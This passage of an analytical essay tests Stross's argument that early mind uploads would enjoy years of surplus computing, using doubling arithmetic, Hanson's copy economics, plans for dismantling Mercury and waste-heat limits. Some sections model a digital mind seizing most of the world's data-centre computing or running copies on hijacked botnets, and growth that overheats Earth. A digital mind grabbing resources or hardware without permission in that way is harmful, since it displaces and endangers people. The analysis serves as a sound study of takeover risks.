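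The sixth and eighth rows of the table show what would happen if Stross's doubt about microtubules proved right. The surplus would disappear, and his argument from abundance would fail. But the superintelligence would also be less frightening because, as he noted, it would lose most of its advantage over humans. A computer that could otherwise have run an upload ten billion times faster than a biological brain would run it only as fast as the brain.

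Both effects are smaller if people wait to upload until the hardware is affordable, as they presumably would. Companies are spending close to a trillion dollars a year on AI chips and data centres, so suppose that all suitable computers are worth about a trillion dollars. If the hardware for one upload costs a million dollars at that time, those computers can run about a million uploads, however much computing power a brain needs. A more complex brain would delay the first upload, perhaps by decades, but would not reduce the surplus on the day it happened. Running a mind a thousand times faster would still cost about a billion dollars.

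By this reckoning, the surplus depends on the price of the hardware when uploading begins. A government that spent a billion dollars on a single upload would start with a surplus of only a thousand. If scanning delays the first upload until the hardware costs a thousand dollars, the surplus is a billion. Brain scanning and interpretation are now much further from what uploading requires than computing power is, so the larger surpluses seem more likely.

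Cheap hardware may take a while, though. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy the low end of their range, about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, by about 2019. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a single AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a million dollars still buys only around a tenth of that. If chips stopped improving, an upload at the high end might never be affordable, in which case the question of a window would not arise.

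### How long a surplus lasts

The third premise is that demand takes time to catch up with supply. Stross wrote that this "_will_ take time" but gave no rate of growth. His example of the Matrioshka brain concerns how long it takes to build a supply, but how long conflict is postponed also depends on how fast demand grows.

Suppose that the uploads at first use an amount of computing *D*, that their demand doubles every *T* years and that the supply *S* is fixed. Demand then reaches the supply after

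*T* × log<sub>2</sub>(*S*/*D*) years.

The logarithm is the number of doublings it takes to get from *D* to *S*. A thousandfold surplus, for example, lasts about ten doublings, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024.

| Surplus at the start | Doublings | Demand doubles every month | Every year | Every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 months | 10 years | 100 years |
| 1 million | 20 | 20 months | 20 years | 199 years |
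| 400 million | 29 | 2.4 years | 29 years | 286 years |
| 10 billion | 33 | 2.8 years | 33 years | 332 years |

The surplus in the last row is ten million times the one in the first, but the window is little more than three times as long. The doubling time has a far greater effect, since a window with yearly doubling is twelve times as long as one with monthly doubling. Stross based his optimism on the size of the supply, which matters less. A tenfold error in Moravec's estimate adds or removes only 3.3 doublings. For the window to last at least ten years, demand must take at least 3.6 months to double with a ten-billionfold surplus, or at least six months with a millionfold surplus.

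OpenAI's computing has been doubling about every six months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, roughly seventeenfold. Paying customers and investors drove that growth, but an upload with money could buy the same chips from the same suppliers. A doubling time of six months therefore doesn't require a superintelligence or any new technology.

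The supply of computing power is also growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues put the number of AI chips in data centres at about 20 million in the summer of 2026 and, using Epoch AI's growth rate, expected about 200 million by the end of 2028.

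If supply doubles every *U* years, demand catches up with it after

log<sub>2</sub>(*S*/*D*) ÷ (1/*T* − 1/*U*) years,

provided that demand grows faster. If it grows more slowly, the two never meet. Against a supply that doubles every nine months, demand that doubles only once a year would never use up the surplus while both kept growing at that rate.

If there is a ten-billionfold surplus and demand doubles every month, growth in supply at today's rate, doubling every nine months, lengthens the window only from 2.8 to 3.1 years. If demand doubles every six months, the window lengthens from 17 to 50 years. A 50-year window would seem to support Stross's conclusion, but it requires supply to double 66 times. AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and 66 doublings at today's efficiency would take thousands of times the Sun's output. Better chips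 would reduce this by a large factor, but long before the 66th doubling, growth would depend on how fast uploads could build in space. The real window in this example is therefore probably between 17 and 50 years.

Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent AI developers. If the two use a fifth of the world's AI computing and quadruple their use every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. Epoch AI doubts that the industry could then quadruple its output every year, because a budget of about a trillion dollars would have to more than double every year, which is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

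Uploads might well speed up the development of computer hardware. Sotala describes a "speed explosion" in which digital researchers design faster computers, run on them and finish the next design sooner, until the time needed to build the machines becomes the limit. This would increase the supply of computing power, but the researchers would also use the new computers, so the gap between supply and demand need not widen.

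### Why uploads would want more computing

The first reason is that uploads can enlarge themselves. An upload can use more hardware to run faster, and Hanson assumes that doubling a mind's speed takes twice the hardware. An upload running a thousand times faster than a biological brain would therefore use as much computing as a thousand uploads running at the brain's speed, so it would use up ten of the available doublings on its first day. If a mind needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a single upload running a million times faster would occupy a fortieth of the 20 million H100s. Sandberg and Bostrom's low estimate of what a mind needs is higher, and by that estimate all 20 million together would not be enough for this upload.

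Extra hardware may only speed up an upload to a limited degree. Under Amdahl's law, which Sotala discusses, a program runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times faster if a fraction *f* of it can be divided among *n* processors. If 99 per cent of a mind's work can be divided, a thousand processors make it only 91 times faster, and no number of processors makes it more than a hundred times faster. Such an upload would gain little speed from most of the world's computers until it had redesigned itself. Sotala notes that it could still use the extra processors to follow more trains of thought or consider more things at once, though how much that would improve a human mind is unknown.

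Stross's third premise is strongest for redesign, since nobody understands the brain well enough to say which changes would turn a human mind into a superintelligence. But searching for those changes would itself use computing. Sotala suggests an upload could test modifications on thousands or even millions of copies of itself. A million test copies would use 20 doublings, though only for as long as the test lasted. Better software might reduce demand in the meantime. On one production-planning benchmark that Sotala cites, algorithms became about 43,000 times faster between 1988 and 2003, while hardware became only about 1,000 times faster. A similar gain for uploads would be equivalent to 15 doublings. But each copy would then need much less computing, and the computing saved might be used to run more copies.

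Copying could drive demand up even if no upload ever became more than human. Hanson explained why in *If Uploads Come First* with the example of an uploaded contract lawyer. Suppose lawyers earn $100 an hour and the hardware for one upload rents for $1 an hour. A lender pays for a copy of the lawyer, which can start work at once, without a childhood or law school. The copy repays the loan out of its wages and still has plenty left. The next copy is nearly as profitable. As the number of lawyers grows, their wages fall, but another copy is still worth making at $50 an hour and even at $5. Copying stops only when wages fall to what Hanson calls subsistence, barely enough to pay for the hardware.

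Hanson argued that a few uploads willing to live like that are enough to push wages down, even if most would refuse, as long as the willing ones are too many to agree among themselves to keep wages high. If one capable lawyer accepts low wages, her copies can take over much of the profession. Lenders would look for such people because they are the most likely to repay their loans, and each round of copying would leave more of them in the population. Uploads who were too reluctant to copy themselves, or who made copies merely because they liked having them around, would end up with a shrinking share of the wealth. Hanson expected this selection to favour uploads who spend their income on whatever brings the highest long-term return.

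Hanson described the wage more precisely in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview he gave while writing *The Age of Em* (2016). It would consist of the rent for the hardware, a share of the cost of training the original, and whatever extra pay it takes to get two competent uploads to compete for the job. Each copy's share of the training cost is close to nothing when a billion copies split it. He also thought the economy could double every month, because factories can produce computers much faster than people can raise children. At that rate, the table gives a window of less than three years for a ten-billionfold surplus.

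Those years might feel much longer to an upload. Hanson thought that a typical uploaded office worker might run about a thousand times faster than a human, so 2.8 years would feel like 2,800. Stross's "many years" could therefore be correct in the uploads' subjective time even if the people whom the window is supposed to protect get only a few years.

Hanson's account also undermines the second premise, whatever the doubling time. Stross compared the supply of computing with what one human mind might need. But if copies are cheap and profitable, demand depends on how many of them can earn enough to rent hardware, and no computer stays idle for long. All the computing could be in use even if there were a billion times as much as the first upload needs. Uploads would therefore compete for hardware from early on, even while the total supply grew enormously.

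He expected this state to arrive gradually. Early uploads would lack good bodies and would have to learn most jobs from human co-workers who think at human speed, so the labour market would need time to absorb them. This supports Stross's argument for the first stage, though that stage would probably last years rather than generations.

The theory also assumes that uploads arrive before AI can do the same work. In the interview, Hanson estimated that AI would need another two to four centuries to reach human level in most areas at the pace researchers reported to him. AI has since advanced much faster. Satariano and colleagues report that in May 2026 it solved a mathematical problem that had stumped experts for 80 years. If AI can already do a contract lawyer's work more cheaply, nobody will lend money for a million copies of her. Uploads would then multiply more slowly, but AI would use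 much of the computing power, so less might be free for a new upload.

### Taking most of the supply at once

Broderick (2004), in *Racing toward the spike*, concluded from Hanson's work that if uploads multiply soon after the technology appears, the first ones could take most of the available computing before anyone else can. He added that this assumes uploads will want to remain separate people, as humans do, whereas they might prefer to rewrite themselves and link their minds. That would change the number of uploads, but it may not change how much computing they use.

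Copying would take very little time. Hanson's essay assumes that a brain model occupies 10<sup>15</sup> bits of memory. An ordinary data-centre line carrying 100 billion bits a second could transmit it in just under three hours. If every copy then sent another copy to an empty machine, filling the equivalent of 20 million H100s with 40 million minds, at Hanson's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for each, would take 25 doublings, or about three days. Once suitable computers are available, only money, permission and security can slow the uploads down, so physical limits do not guarantee a window of years.

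An upload might try to use other people's computers without permission. Sotala estimated how many copies of itself a digital mind could run on hacked personal computers. He assumed that it could control 350,000 of them, as many as were in the largest networks of hijacked computers then known. He also assumed that each was a hundred times as powerful as a 2012 computer and that one mind needed 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, which gave 12,000 copies. If a mind needs 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, which is Sandberg and Bostrom's low estimate, the same network could not run even one in real time.

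Data centres offer much more computing power. The two largest that Epoch AI tracks, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together have 2.1 million H100-equivalents, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*. That would be enough for about 420 million copies on Sotala's assumption of 10<sup>13</sup>, or 4,200 on Sandberg and Bostrom's low estimate.

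Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A law-abiding upload would have to rent from such companies and outbid their existing customers. This would protect other users for a while, but an upload could gain access to most of the supply by making deals with these five companies.

The recent history of AI shows how quickly buyers can absorb an apparent abundance of computing. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes how the chip industry switched factories to AI after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and estimates that the supply of AI computing has since grown by a factor of about 1,000. Even so, Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on a graphics processor rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, less than four years after that release, and considers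 a shortage likely if present trends continue. None of these buyers was an upload, but they wanted the same chips that uploads would need.

Shortages also affect others well before anyone has used up the whole supply. The November 2026 edition of the Top500, the twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, contained only 27 new systems, the fewest in its history. ITPro reports that memory and other components have become hard to obtain because the large AI companies dominate the market. These richer buyers made the parts scarce without setting out to delay new supercomputers. Uploads that paid for everything they used could have the same effect on others many doublings before the date that the formula gives.

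Stross's window could still be open at that point, because it closes only when the competition harms people who have not uploaded. These people need food, land and electricity, but most could live without AI chips. A shortage of computing would first affect people who still hoped to upload. If they had savings, they could buy hardware for roughly what it cost to make, however poor the existing uploads were. If they had to earn a living, they would compete with copies that had spent what felt like centuries learning the job at high speed. Hanson thought copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job if scanning a brain cost much more than copying an upload, or if hardware was cheap enough for even the earliest uploads to run very fast.

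## How long it takes to turn planets into computers

Stross left his readers to work out how long it would take to turn the solar system into a Matrioshka brain. Robert Bradbury, a member of the list who had come up with the Matrioshka brain two years earlier, had already started. In *Matrioshka Brains*, Bradbury (1999) proposed projecting how quickly a civilisation like ours would approach physical limits. In July 1999 he told the list that self-copying machines could take Mercury apart in 11 days. In September he wrote that people could surround the Sun with microprocessors within 300 years if silicon wafer production kept growing at its current rate.

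Bradbury's estimate of 300 years is about ten thousand times as long as the 11-day estimate, mainly because Bradbury had much slower machines in mind. The stages of the work are the same in both. Factories on Earth produce robots and more factories, until some set of machines can copy itself without supplies from elsewhere. Those machines travel to a planet or an asteroid, dig up rock, refine it and launch it into space. Some of the material becomes solar collectors, which beam power back to the mine so it can launch more. The rest becomes computers and the radiators that cool them.

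### The energy it takes to lift a planet

A planet's binding energy is the energy it takes to pull all of its matter apart against gravity. For a planet of mass *M* and radius *R* with the same density throughout, it is

3*GM*<sup>2</sup> ÷ 5*R*,

where *G* is the gravitational constant. The formula gives 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules for Mercury, 2.2 × 10<sup>32</sup> for Earth and 2.1 × 10<sup>36</sup> for Jupiter. Earth's real figure is nearer 2.5 × 10<sup>32</sup>, because its iron core puts extra mass close to the centre, and Jupiter's is also somewhat higher than the formula suggests. Dividing the binding energy by the available power gives the shortest possible time for the job, with no losses at all.

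| Planet | Binding energy (joules) | With the Sun's whole output | With the sunlight that strikes the planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 79 minutes | 330,000 years |
| Earth | 2.5 × 10<sup>32</sup> | 7.6 days | 45 million years |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10<sup>36</sup> | 170 years | 85 billion years |

Machines powered only by the sunlight that falls on them would dismantle a planet very slowly. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* makes this point about microscopic robots. Separating rock into its elements takes about 10 megajoules per kilogram, so even perfectly efficient robots under the noon sun on Mercury could process only 26 millimetres of rock a day, and lifting it off the planet would take additional energy. Taking a planet apart in a reasonable time requires building solar collectors in space first.

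Stross wrote of the whole solar system. If he meant this literally, he was right about the "many years", because Jupiter has more than twice the mass of all the other planets together, and a finished shell of collectors would need 170 years to take it apart. Only another source of energy could shorten this. Fusing about two millionths of Jupiter's mass would release enough, but nobody can build a reactor that runs on ordinary hydrogen. The other outer planets are much easier to take apart. Bradbury (1999), in *Self-replicating factories*, allowed at least 12 years of all available power for Uranus, Neptune and Pluto. Overcoming their gravity takes only about two and a half years of the Sun's output, so he must have assumed large losses.

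But an upload could compete with people long before it reached Jupiter. The inner planets take far less energy to convert, and the time needed depends mostly on how long it takes to build the machines.

### How fast industry could grow

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts. Reaching the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, would take 44 doublings. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* puts the doubling time of the world economy at about 900 years for most of the last seven millennia and about 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. If energy use doubled every 15 years, the 44 doublings would take 660 years, and Stross's window would leave plenty of time.

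In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that growth is this slow only because factories can't produce workers. He assumes an AI that can do any mental work a human can, and argues that it could also operate robots. He uses US government data on what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017 to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it put everything it produced into more machines. He finds that it would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

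The argument also applies to uploads, which by definition can do a human's mental work, but it depends on their cost. Binder finds that the growth rate hardly changes if robots and chips become ten times as expensive, but an upload on million-dollar hardware would cost more than thirty times as much as the $30,000 robot in his example. Early uploads might therefore be too expensive to replace the workforce. Growth would also start slowly, since there are few robots today and the machine tools for building them are scarce. Electricity supply would slow growth the most, because power stations need so much capital. Binder expects generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

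Other estimates are shorter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that a $100,000 humanoid robot could earn enough in six months to pay for another. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Hanson's blog, supports his one-month estimate by noting that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week. They expect three phases, in which AI first directs human labour, then runs factories that replicate themselves, and finally builds things atom by atom.

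| Doubling time | What it assumes | 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | The economy as it is | 660 years |
| 2 years | Full automation, no fossil fuels | 88 years |
| 1 year | Full automation with the methods of 2017 | 44 years |
| 6 months | Robots that pay for their own copies | 22 years |
| 1 month | An economy that grows as fast as factories can | 3.7 years |
| 1 week | Machines that nobody has designed yet | 10 months |

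The evidence gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. Yearly doubling relies on production methods that companies already use, although nobody has run them without people. Monthly doubling assumes that mines and power stations can keep up with the factories. The usual evidence for anything faster is biological. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions duckweed, which can double its mass in less than two days, and a bacterium that doubles in under ten minutes. But duckweed floats in a solution of everything it needs and doesn't have to produce computer chips.

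All of these rates also become harder to sustain away from Earth, where most of the 44 doublings have to happen. In principle, the sunlight that strikes Earth is enough for 13 of them, and for far fewer if people are to go on living there.

### Machines that copy themselves

A factory on Earth can order parts from any of Binder's 402 industries, while one on Mercury has to make them itself or wait for a delivery. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) similarly distinguishes ordinary manufacturing, which can produce huge numbers of robots, from growth in which robots reproduce themselves. To match the human population by 2050, the number of androids would have to rise by 73.5 per cent a year, doubling about every 15 months. Conventional factories could in principle achieve this even if no robot could build another from raw materials.

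Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from rock and sunlight, but designs exist. NASA published a plan for a self-replicating lunar factory in 1980, and the same year Robert Freitas, who had worked on the plan, designed a space probe that could reproduce. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the probe's replicator a mass of 500 tons and a copying time of 500 years, mostly because it gathers fuel slowly. Starting from one replicator, the population would match the mass of Mercury after 59 doublings, or about 30,000 years.

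Bradbury asked Freitas in 1998 what a factory of molecular machines would do better than NASA's version. Freitas answered that "the parts count is lower". A molecular factory could work with 10 to 15 kinds of parts, each a chemical element, while a large one needs thousands of different components. Bradbury doubted that the parts had to be as small as single atoms. He suggested building blocks between a thousandth of a millimetre and a millimetre in size, with simple processors and hooks for snapping together. He hoped that they would copy themselves nearly as fast as molecular machines, though he had no working example of either.

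Smaller machines tend to copy themselves faster. Sandberg's blog page *What kinds of grand futures are there?* uses a rule of thumb, fitted to organisms and machine designs, in which a replicator 10,000 times heavier takes ten times as long to copy itself. Something the size of a bacterium needs half an hour, while a hundred-tonne factory or tree needs 5.6 years. Sandberg calculates that replicators would take between 32 hours and 378 years, depending on their size, to convert enough material for a very light shell around the Sun into more replicators. His formula assumes they start with a total mass of one kilogram. If they start from a single replicator instead, the range becomes 58 hours to about 290 years.

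He himself rejects the shortest estimate, because no planet receives enough energy for so many bacteria-sized machines to lift its matter into space. The longest estimate is more interesting because it assumes nothing that grows faster than a tree.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out the best-known plan for the next stage. They chose Mercury because it is close to the Sun, contains plenty of metal and has weak gravity. In their plan, machines mine the surface and launch material with mass drivers, long electromagnetic tracks that fling cargo into space. The material becomes collectors that orbit the Sun, turn sunlight into power and beam it back to Mercury. The added power lets the machines launch more material, which becomes more collectors.

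The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A third of the sunlight that reaches the collectors arrives at the mine as usable energy, and a tenth of that goes into lifting material. The rest is used to break chemical bonds and process the material, or is lost. Half of Mercury's material is suitable for making collectors. It takes five years to turn material into a collector and move it into the right orbit.

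These assumptions allow very fast growth. The first square kilometre supplies about 3 gigawatts, 0.3 of which go into launching. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so five years of launches put about 5.3 million tonnes into space. Half of this becomes collectors weighing 3.92 kilograms per square metre, enough for about 670 square kilometres. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that repeating this process a few times would use up Mercury in 31 years and 85 days. Most of the mass would disappear in the last four years, so an observer on Earth would see little change in the planet for the first 25.

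A simplified calculation from the same assumptions gives 35 years, which is close enough to show what the result depends on. The table shows how the result changes with the time it takes to process and place a collector, and with the share of the mine's energy used for lifting.

| Time to process and place a collector | A tenth of the energy goes into lifting | A hundredth does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 62 years | 99 years |
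| 5 years | 35 years | 59 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 19 years |
| 1 month | 1.7 years | 5.2 years |

If each collector takes years to make and place, that delay largely determines the total time, and wasting ten times as much energy less than doubles it. If the delay is one month, the same waste triples the total time. The size of the first array hardly matters in the original plan, since starting with 100 square kilometres instead of one would save less than five years.

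Sandberg's blog calculates how fast the shell would grow if there were no delay. He assumes that each square metre takes about 40 megajoules to lift and process, roughly the energy needed for material from Earth, and that collectors supply 300 watts per square metre. The area then grows by a factor of 2.7 every 37 hours, and the shell is complete in 78 days. But he adds that moving something over the distance between Earth and the Sun naturally takes about a year. Transport would be the slowest step once the collectors have to spread around the Sun.

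Bradbury also assumes almost no delay in his 11-day figure. He says in *SPACE* (1999) that the plan needs machines that double their mass as fast as nanotechnology might allow. He thought the speed depended on how thin the collectors could be and how long it took to get them to the far side of the Sun. Eugene Leitl, who was discussing the plan with him, thought the bottleneck was something else.

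### Waste heat

Leitl objected that Mercury is already very hot, and that beaming much more power to it would destroy the machinery. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* later raised the same objection to Armstrong and Sandberg's plan and quantified it. A hot surface radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If all the Sun's output turned to heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away.

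The plan never sends that much energy. In the simplified calculation, the working collectors catch less than one per cent of the Sun's output when the last of Mercury's material leaves, because most of the others are still being made. That would still heat the surface above 18,000 kelvin if nine tenths of the energy became heat, and no known material stays solid above about 4,000 kelvin.

If the surface must stay below a certain temperature, how long the job takes depends on that temperature and on how much of the energy becomes heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* generously assumes that half does. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures allow for up to nine tenths, though some of that would go into chemical bonds.

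| Highest surface temperature | What happens there | Half becomes heat | Nine tenths become heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant material melts | 50 years | 470 years |
| 3,000 K | Iron and rock boil | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 2,000 K | Iron and rock melt | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 1,000 K | Iron and rock stay solid | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |

Heat rather than copying time would therefore limit how fast the whole planet could be removed. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling the core but don't include heat in their model, so their estimate of 31 years is too short for the plan they describe. Earth would be even harder to take apart, because doing it in a thousand years would keep the surface at about 4,000 kelvin if half of the energy became heat.

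*Planetary Dismantlement* (Bradbury, 1999) offers Leitl several answers. Beams of a single well-chosen colour would let receivers turn 70 to 90 per cent of the light into electricity. The planet could absorb some of the heat, and the cargo could carry some away. Radiators on top of diamond towers could get rid of the rest, and the towers could grow as the power increased.

These would help, but not enough for his schedule. Even if 90 per cent of the energy went into lifting, removing Mercury in 11 days would produce about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> watts of heat, and radiators at 1,500 kelvin would need ten thousand times the planet's surface area. The planet itself could absorb little of the heat, which spreads only a few tens of metres through rock in a decade. Bradbury's last resort was to vaporise Mercury and let the vapour condense on cool surfaces far away. This needs less machinery on the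 ground, but the surfaces would have to collect about 10<sup>17</sup> kilograms of vapour every second.

### Collecting sunlight without using up a planet

A better way to avoid the heat is to use much less of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg got their 3.92 kilograms per square metre by spreading half of the planet over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun. That would make a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, which they call ample. Sandberg later reported a suggestion by Eric Drexler, who developed the idea of nanotechnology, to use a film weighing 0.78 grams per square metre. The pressure of sunlight on the film would balance the Sun's gravity, so it would hover without orbiting.

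Enough of this film to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance would weigh about 3.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> kilograms, which is a ten-thousandth of Mercury's mass, or 1.4 per cent of the asteroid belt's. If half of the mined material were suitable and nine tenths of the energy became heat, the launches would take only about two and a half years, even with Mercury's surface kept below 2,000 kelvin. Asteroids would be easier to cool because they are small and far apart, but the sunlight there is weaker, so the first collectors would take longer to gather as much energy as was used to make them.

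The film is only a mirror, and the engines that turn light into power would add weight. If they made the whole system a hundred times heavier, the asteroid belt would no longer supply enough material, but one per cent of Mercury would.

Stross measured the window by the time it takes to convert the solar system. But an upload could capture all of the Sun's output while leaving nearly all of the planets' mass in place, so energy would become scarce before matter. An upload that had left Earth alone because there was plenty of matter elsewhere might still want its sunlight.

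### Computers and radiators

The uploads would need computers as well as collectors. Bradbury's estimate of 300 years assumed ordinary microchips and a growth rate that the industry had already achieved. Another poster, Hal, replied that the same reasoning could have led someone in the 19th century to predict a shell made of horse manure. Bradbury admitted that extrapolation has problems, but said that silicon is at least a decent building material. He expected the supply of silicon to run out if growth continued.

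*Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* points out that rocky planets consist mostly of iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, while the icy crusts of the outer moons contain hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. A machine designed for one would have very little to build with on the other. Even on a single planet, machines would have to carry materials over long distances, which would require roads, trucks and factories. The post estimates that a swarm around the Sun would take at least several centuries to build, and more likely many millennia. That seems too pessimistic for thin collectors, which could be mostly metal, but the argument is a serious objection to fast estimates for computers. Bradbury wanted to build them with diamond, and most of the solar system's accessible carbon is in the outer planets and comets.

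He thought the computers themselves would need surprisingly little material. He wrote that Mercury or the Moon had enough mass for processors that could use all of the Sun's power, if it contained the right elements. The radiators are the heavy part of a Matrioshka brain, because all the energy that goes into a computer comes out as heat, and a cool radiator gives off very little heat per square metre.

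Bradbury assumed that each square metre of radiator would have a mass of about one kilogram. Radiating the Sun's whole output at 600 kelvin would then take a sixth of Mercury's mass. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, it would take two and a half times Mercury's mass, and at 100 kelvin about 11 times Earth's. Colder computers can do more with the same energy, because the minimum energy for an ordinary operation is proportional to temperature. But halving the temperature at best doubles the computing, and it requires 16 times as much radiator.

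The first large gains in computing would therefore take little matter, if somebody could build processors that work at 600 kelvin, a temperature that would ruin today's chips. Only the last few doublings would require whole planets. An upload that always wanted more computing would eventually have a use for the planets, but one satisfied with half as much could leave most of them in place.

### Signal delay

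Long signal delays would tend to split a computer as wide as Earth's orbit into separate minds. Three weeks after Stross's post, Sandberg (1999) reviewed the limits on such computers, including communication, in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*. Keith Henson, an early member of the Extropians list, concluded in a 2012 essay that uploads would have no reason to build Matrioshka brains. Resch (2024) quotes the essay in full in *Upload/Download*.

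Henson expects uploads to compete over how fast they can think, and considers a speed a million times that of a biological brain. At that speed, a reply from the far side of Earth's orbit would take 63 subjective years. (Henson gives 2,169 years, but his figure doesn't follow from the distance.) Uploads who want to talk without long pauses would have to live close together, no more than 300 metres apart if they accept a delay of two subjective seconds for a reply.

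He then calculates that about 28 million people could live on the surface of a sphere 300 metres across, at 100 minds per square metre. Every tenfold increase in speed shrinks the area a hundredfold, so a community running ten times faster would have room for 280,000.

Signal delay limits the size of each community, but there could still be many communities. Uploads that copy themselves for profit, as Hanson expects, could fill many of Henson's spheres, and a sphere around Mercury would work about as well for its residents as one on Earth. Signal delay would therefore keep uploads from turning the planets into computers only if they care more about their own speed and their neighbours than about how many of them there are.

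It also gives the fastest uploads a reason to stay close to their trading partners. Henson put his spheres in the deep ocean, where cold water could carry off the heat. Each would use about 540 gigawatts, roughly 15 per cent of the electricity the world generates today.

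## When expansion would reach people on Earth and what sparing them would cost

Seven of Henson's spheres would use about as much electricity as the whole world generates now. Uploads could therefore compete with people for electricity that people need before expanding as far as Mercury. Any expansion would start with existing factories, power stations and computers, which are on Earth.

The earliest growth might be good for people. As long as the expansion depended on human labour, the uploads directing it would want their workers fed, housed and healthy. But people can only work so efficiently, and *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay about AI, predicts that robots will meet further demand for labour. From then on, growing food for people would be only one possible use of the land.

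### What people and computers both need

Sandberg thought uploads would probably spread out into new resources instead of fighting over the same ones. Replying to him on 8 December 1999, nine days after Stross's post, Bradbury told the list about a new paper in *Nature* by the ecologists Jef Huisman and Franz Weissing, which seemed to explain why weaker species survive alongside stronger ones. As he understood it, a species multiplies until it runs out of the nutrient it is best at harvesting, and another species that depends on a different nutrient can then go on growing. An environment with more nutrients can therefore support more species. Bradbury noted that living things depend on a few essential elements, while computronium could use dozens.

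Both men were thinking of competition among uploads, but their reasoning also applies to competition between uploads and biological people. The two groups can coexist as long as shortages of different resources limit them.

| Resource | People | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Need it for heating, water supply and industry | Need it to run |
| Land | Need it for food and housing | Need it for solar panels and factories |
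| Fresh water | Need it to drink and to grow crops | Often use it for cooling, but could use seawater |
| Cool air | Die if heat and humidity rise too far | Work in hot air, but need more cooling |
| Visible light | Need it to grow crops | Can run on any source of power |
| Oxygen | Need it to breathe | Do not need it |
| Pure silicon and rare metals | Could survive without them | Need them for chips |

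If uploads are short of chips, people can go on eating as before. Once uploads can make enough chips, the next shortage will probably be of electricity or of land to generate it on, and people need both. Bradbury's argument is then no longer a reason to think people are safe. He also argued only that weaker species would survive, not that they would have control. He added that while some minds waited for their favourite nutrient, others would be multiplying on something else and "getting ready to become the dominant species".

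### Waste heat

Cool air is the least obvious resource that growth on Earth would use up. Almost all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can only get rid of heat by radiating it into space. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight. One per cent of that is about 60 times humanity's present energy use, which would reach that level after roughly six doublings.

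The fourth-power law that limits the work on Mercury also applies to Earth, whose average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. If waste heat adds a fraction *f* to the sunlight that Earth absorbs, the new temperature is roughly

288 × (1 + *f*)<sup>1/4</sup> kelvin.

| Doublings of present energy use | Waste heat compared with absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
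| 6 | 1% | 0.8 °C |
| 8 | 4% | 3 °C |
| 10 | 17% | 11 °C |
| 12 | 67% | 40 °C |
| 13.4 | 180% | 85 °C, and the oceans boil |

The formula leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice and the extra water vapour in warmer air, which would more than double the early figures. With these feedbacks, six doublings would warm the planet by nearly two degrees, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases. Some climate models predict that about a tenth more absorbed energy would start a runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans evaporate. In that case, nine or ten doublings would make Earth uninhabitable.

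All of this would happen within the first 13 or so of the 44 doublings between present energy use and the Sun's whole output. If energy use doubled every year, people would have six years before the waste heat reached one per cent of absorbed sunlight, and perhaps nine before the climate became deadly. Uploads would need another 35 years to capture all of the Sun's light. If it doubled every month, people would have six to nine months, and capturing all of the Sun's light would take 3.7 years. If the uploads generate and use their power on Earth, people here would therefore have far less time than it takes to convert the solar system, which is the period Stross suggests considering.

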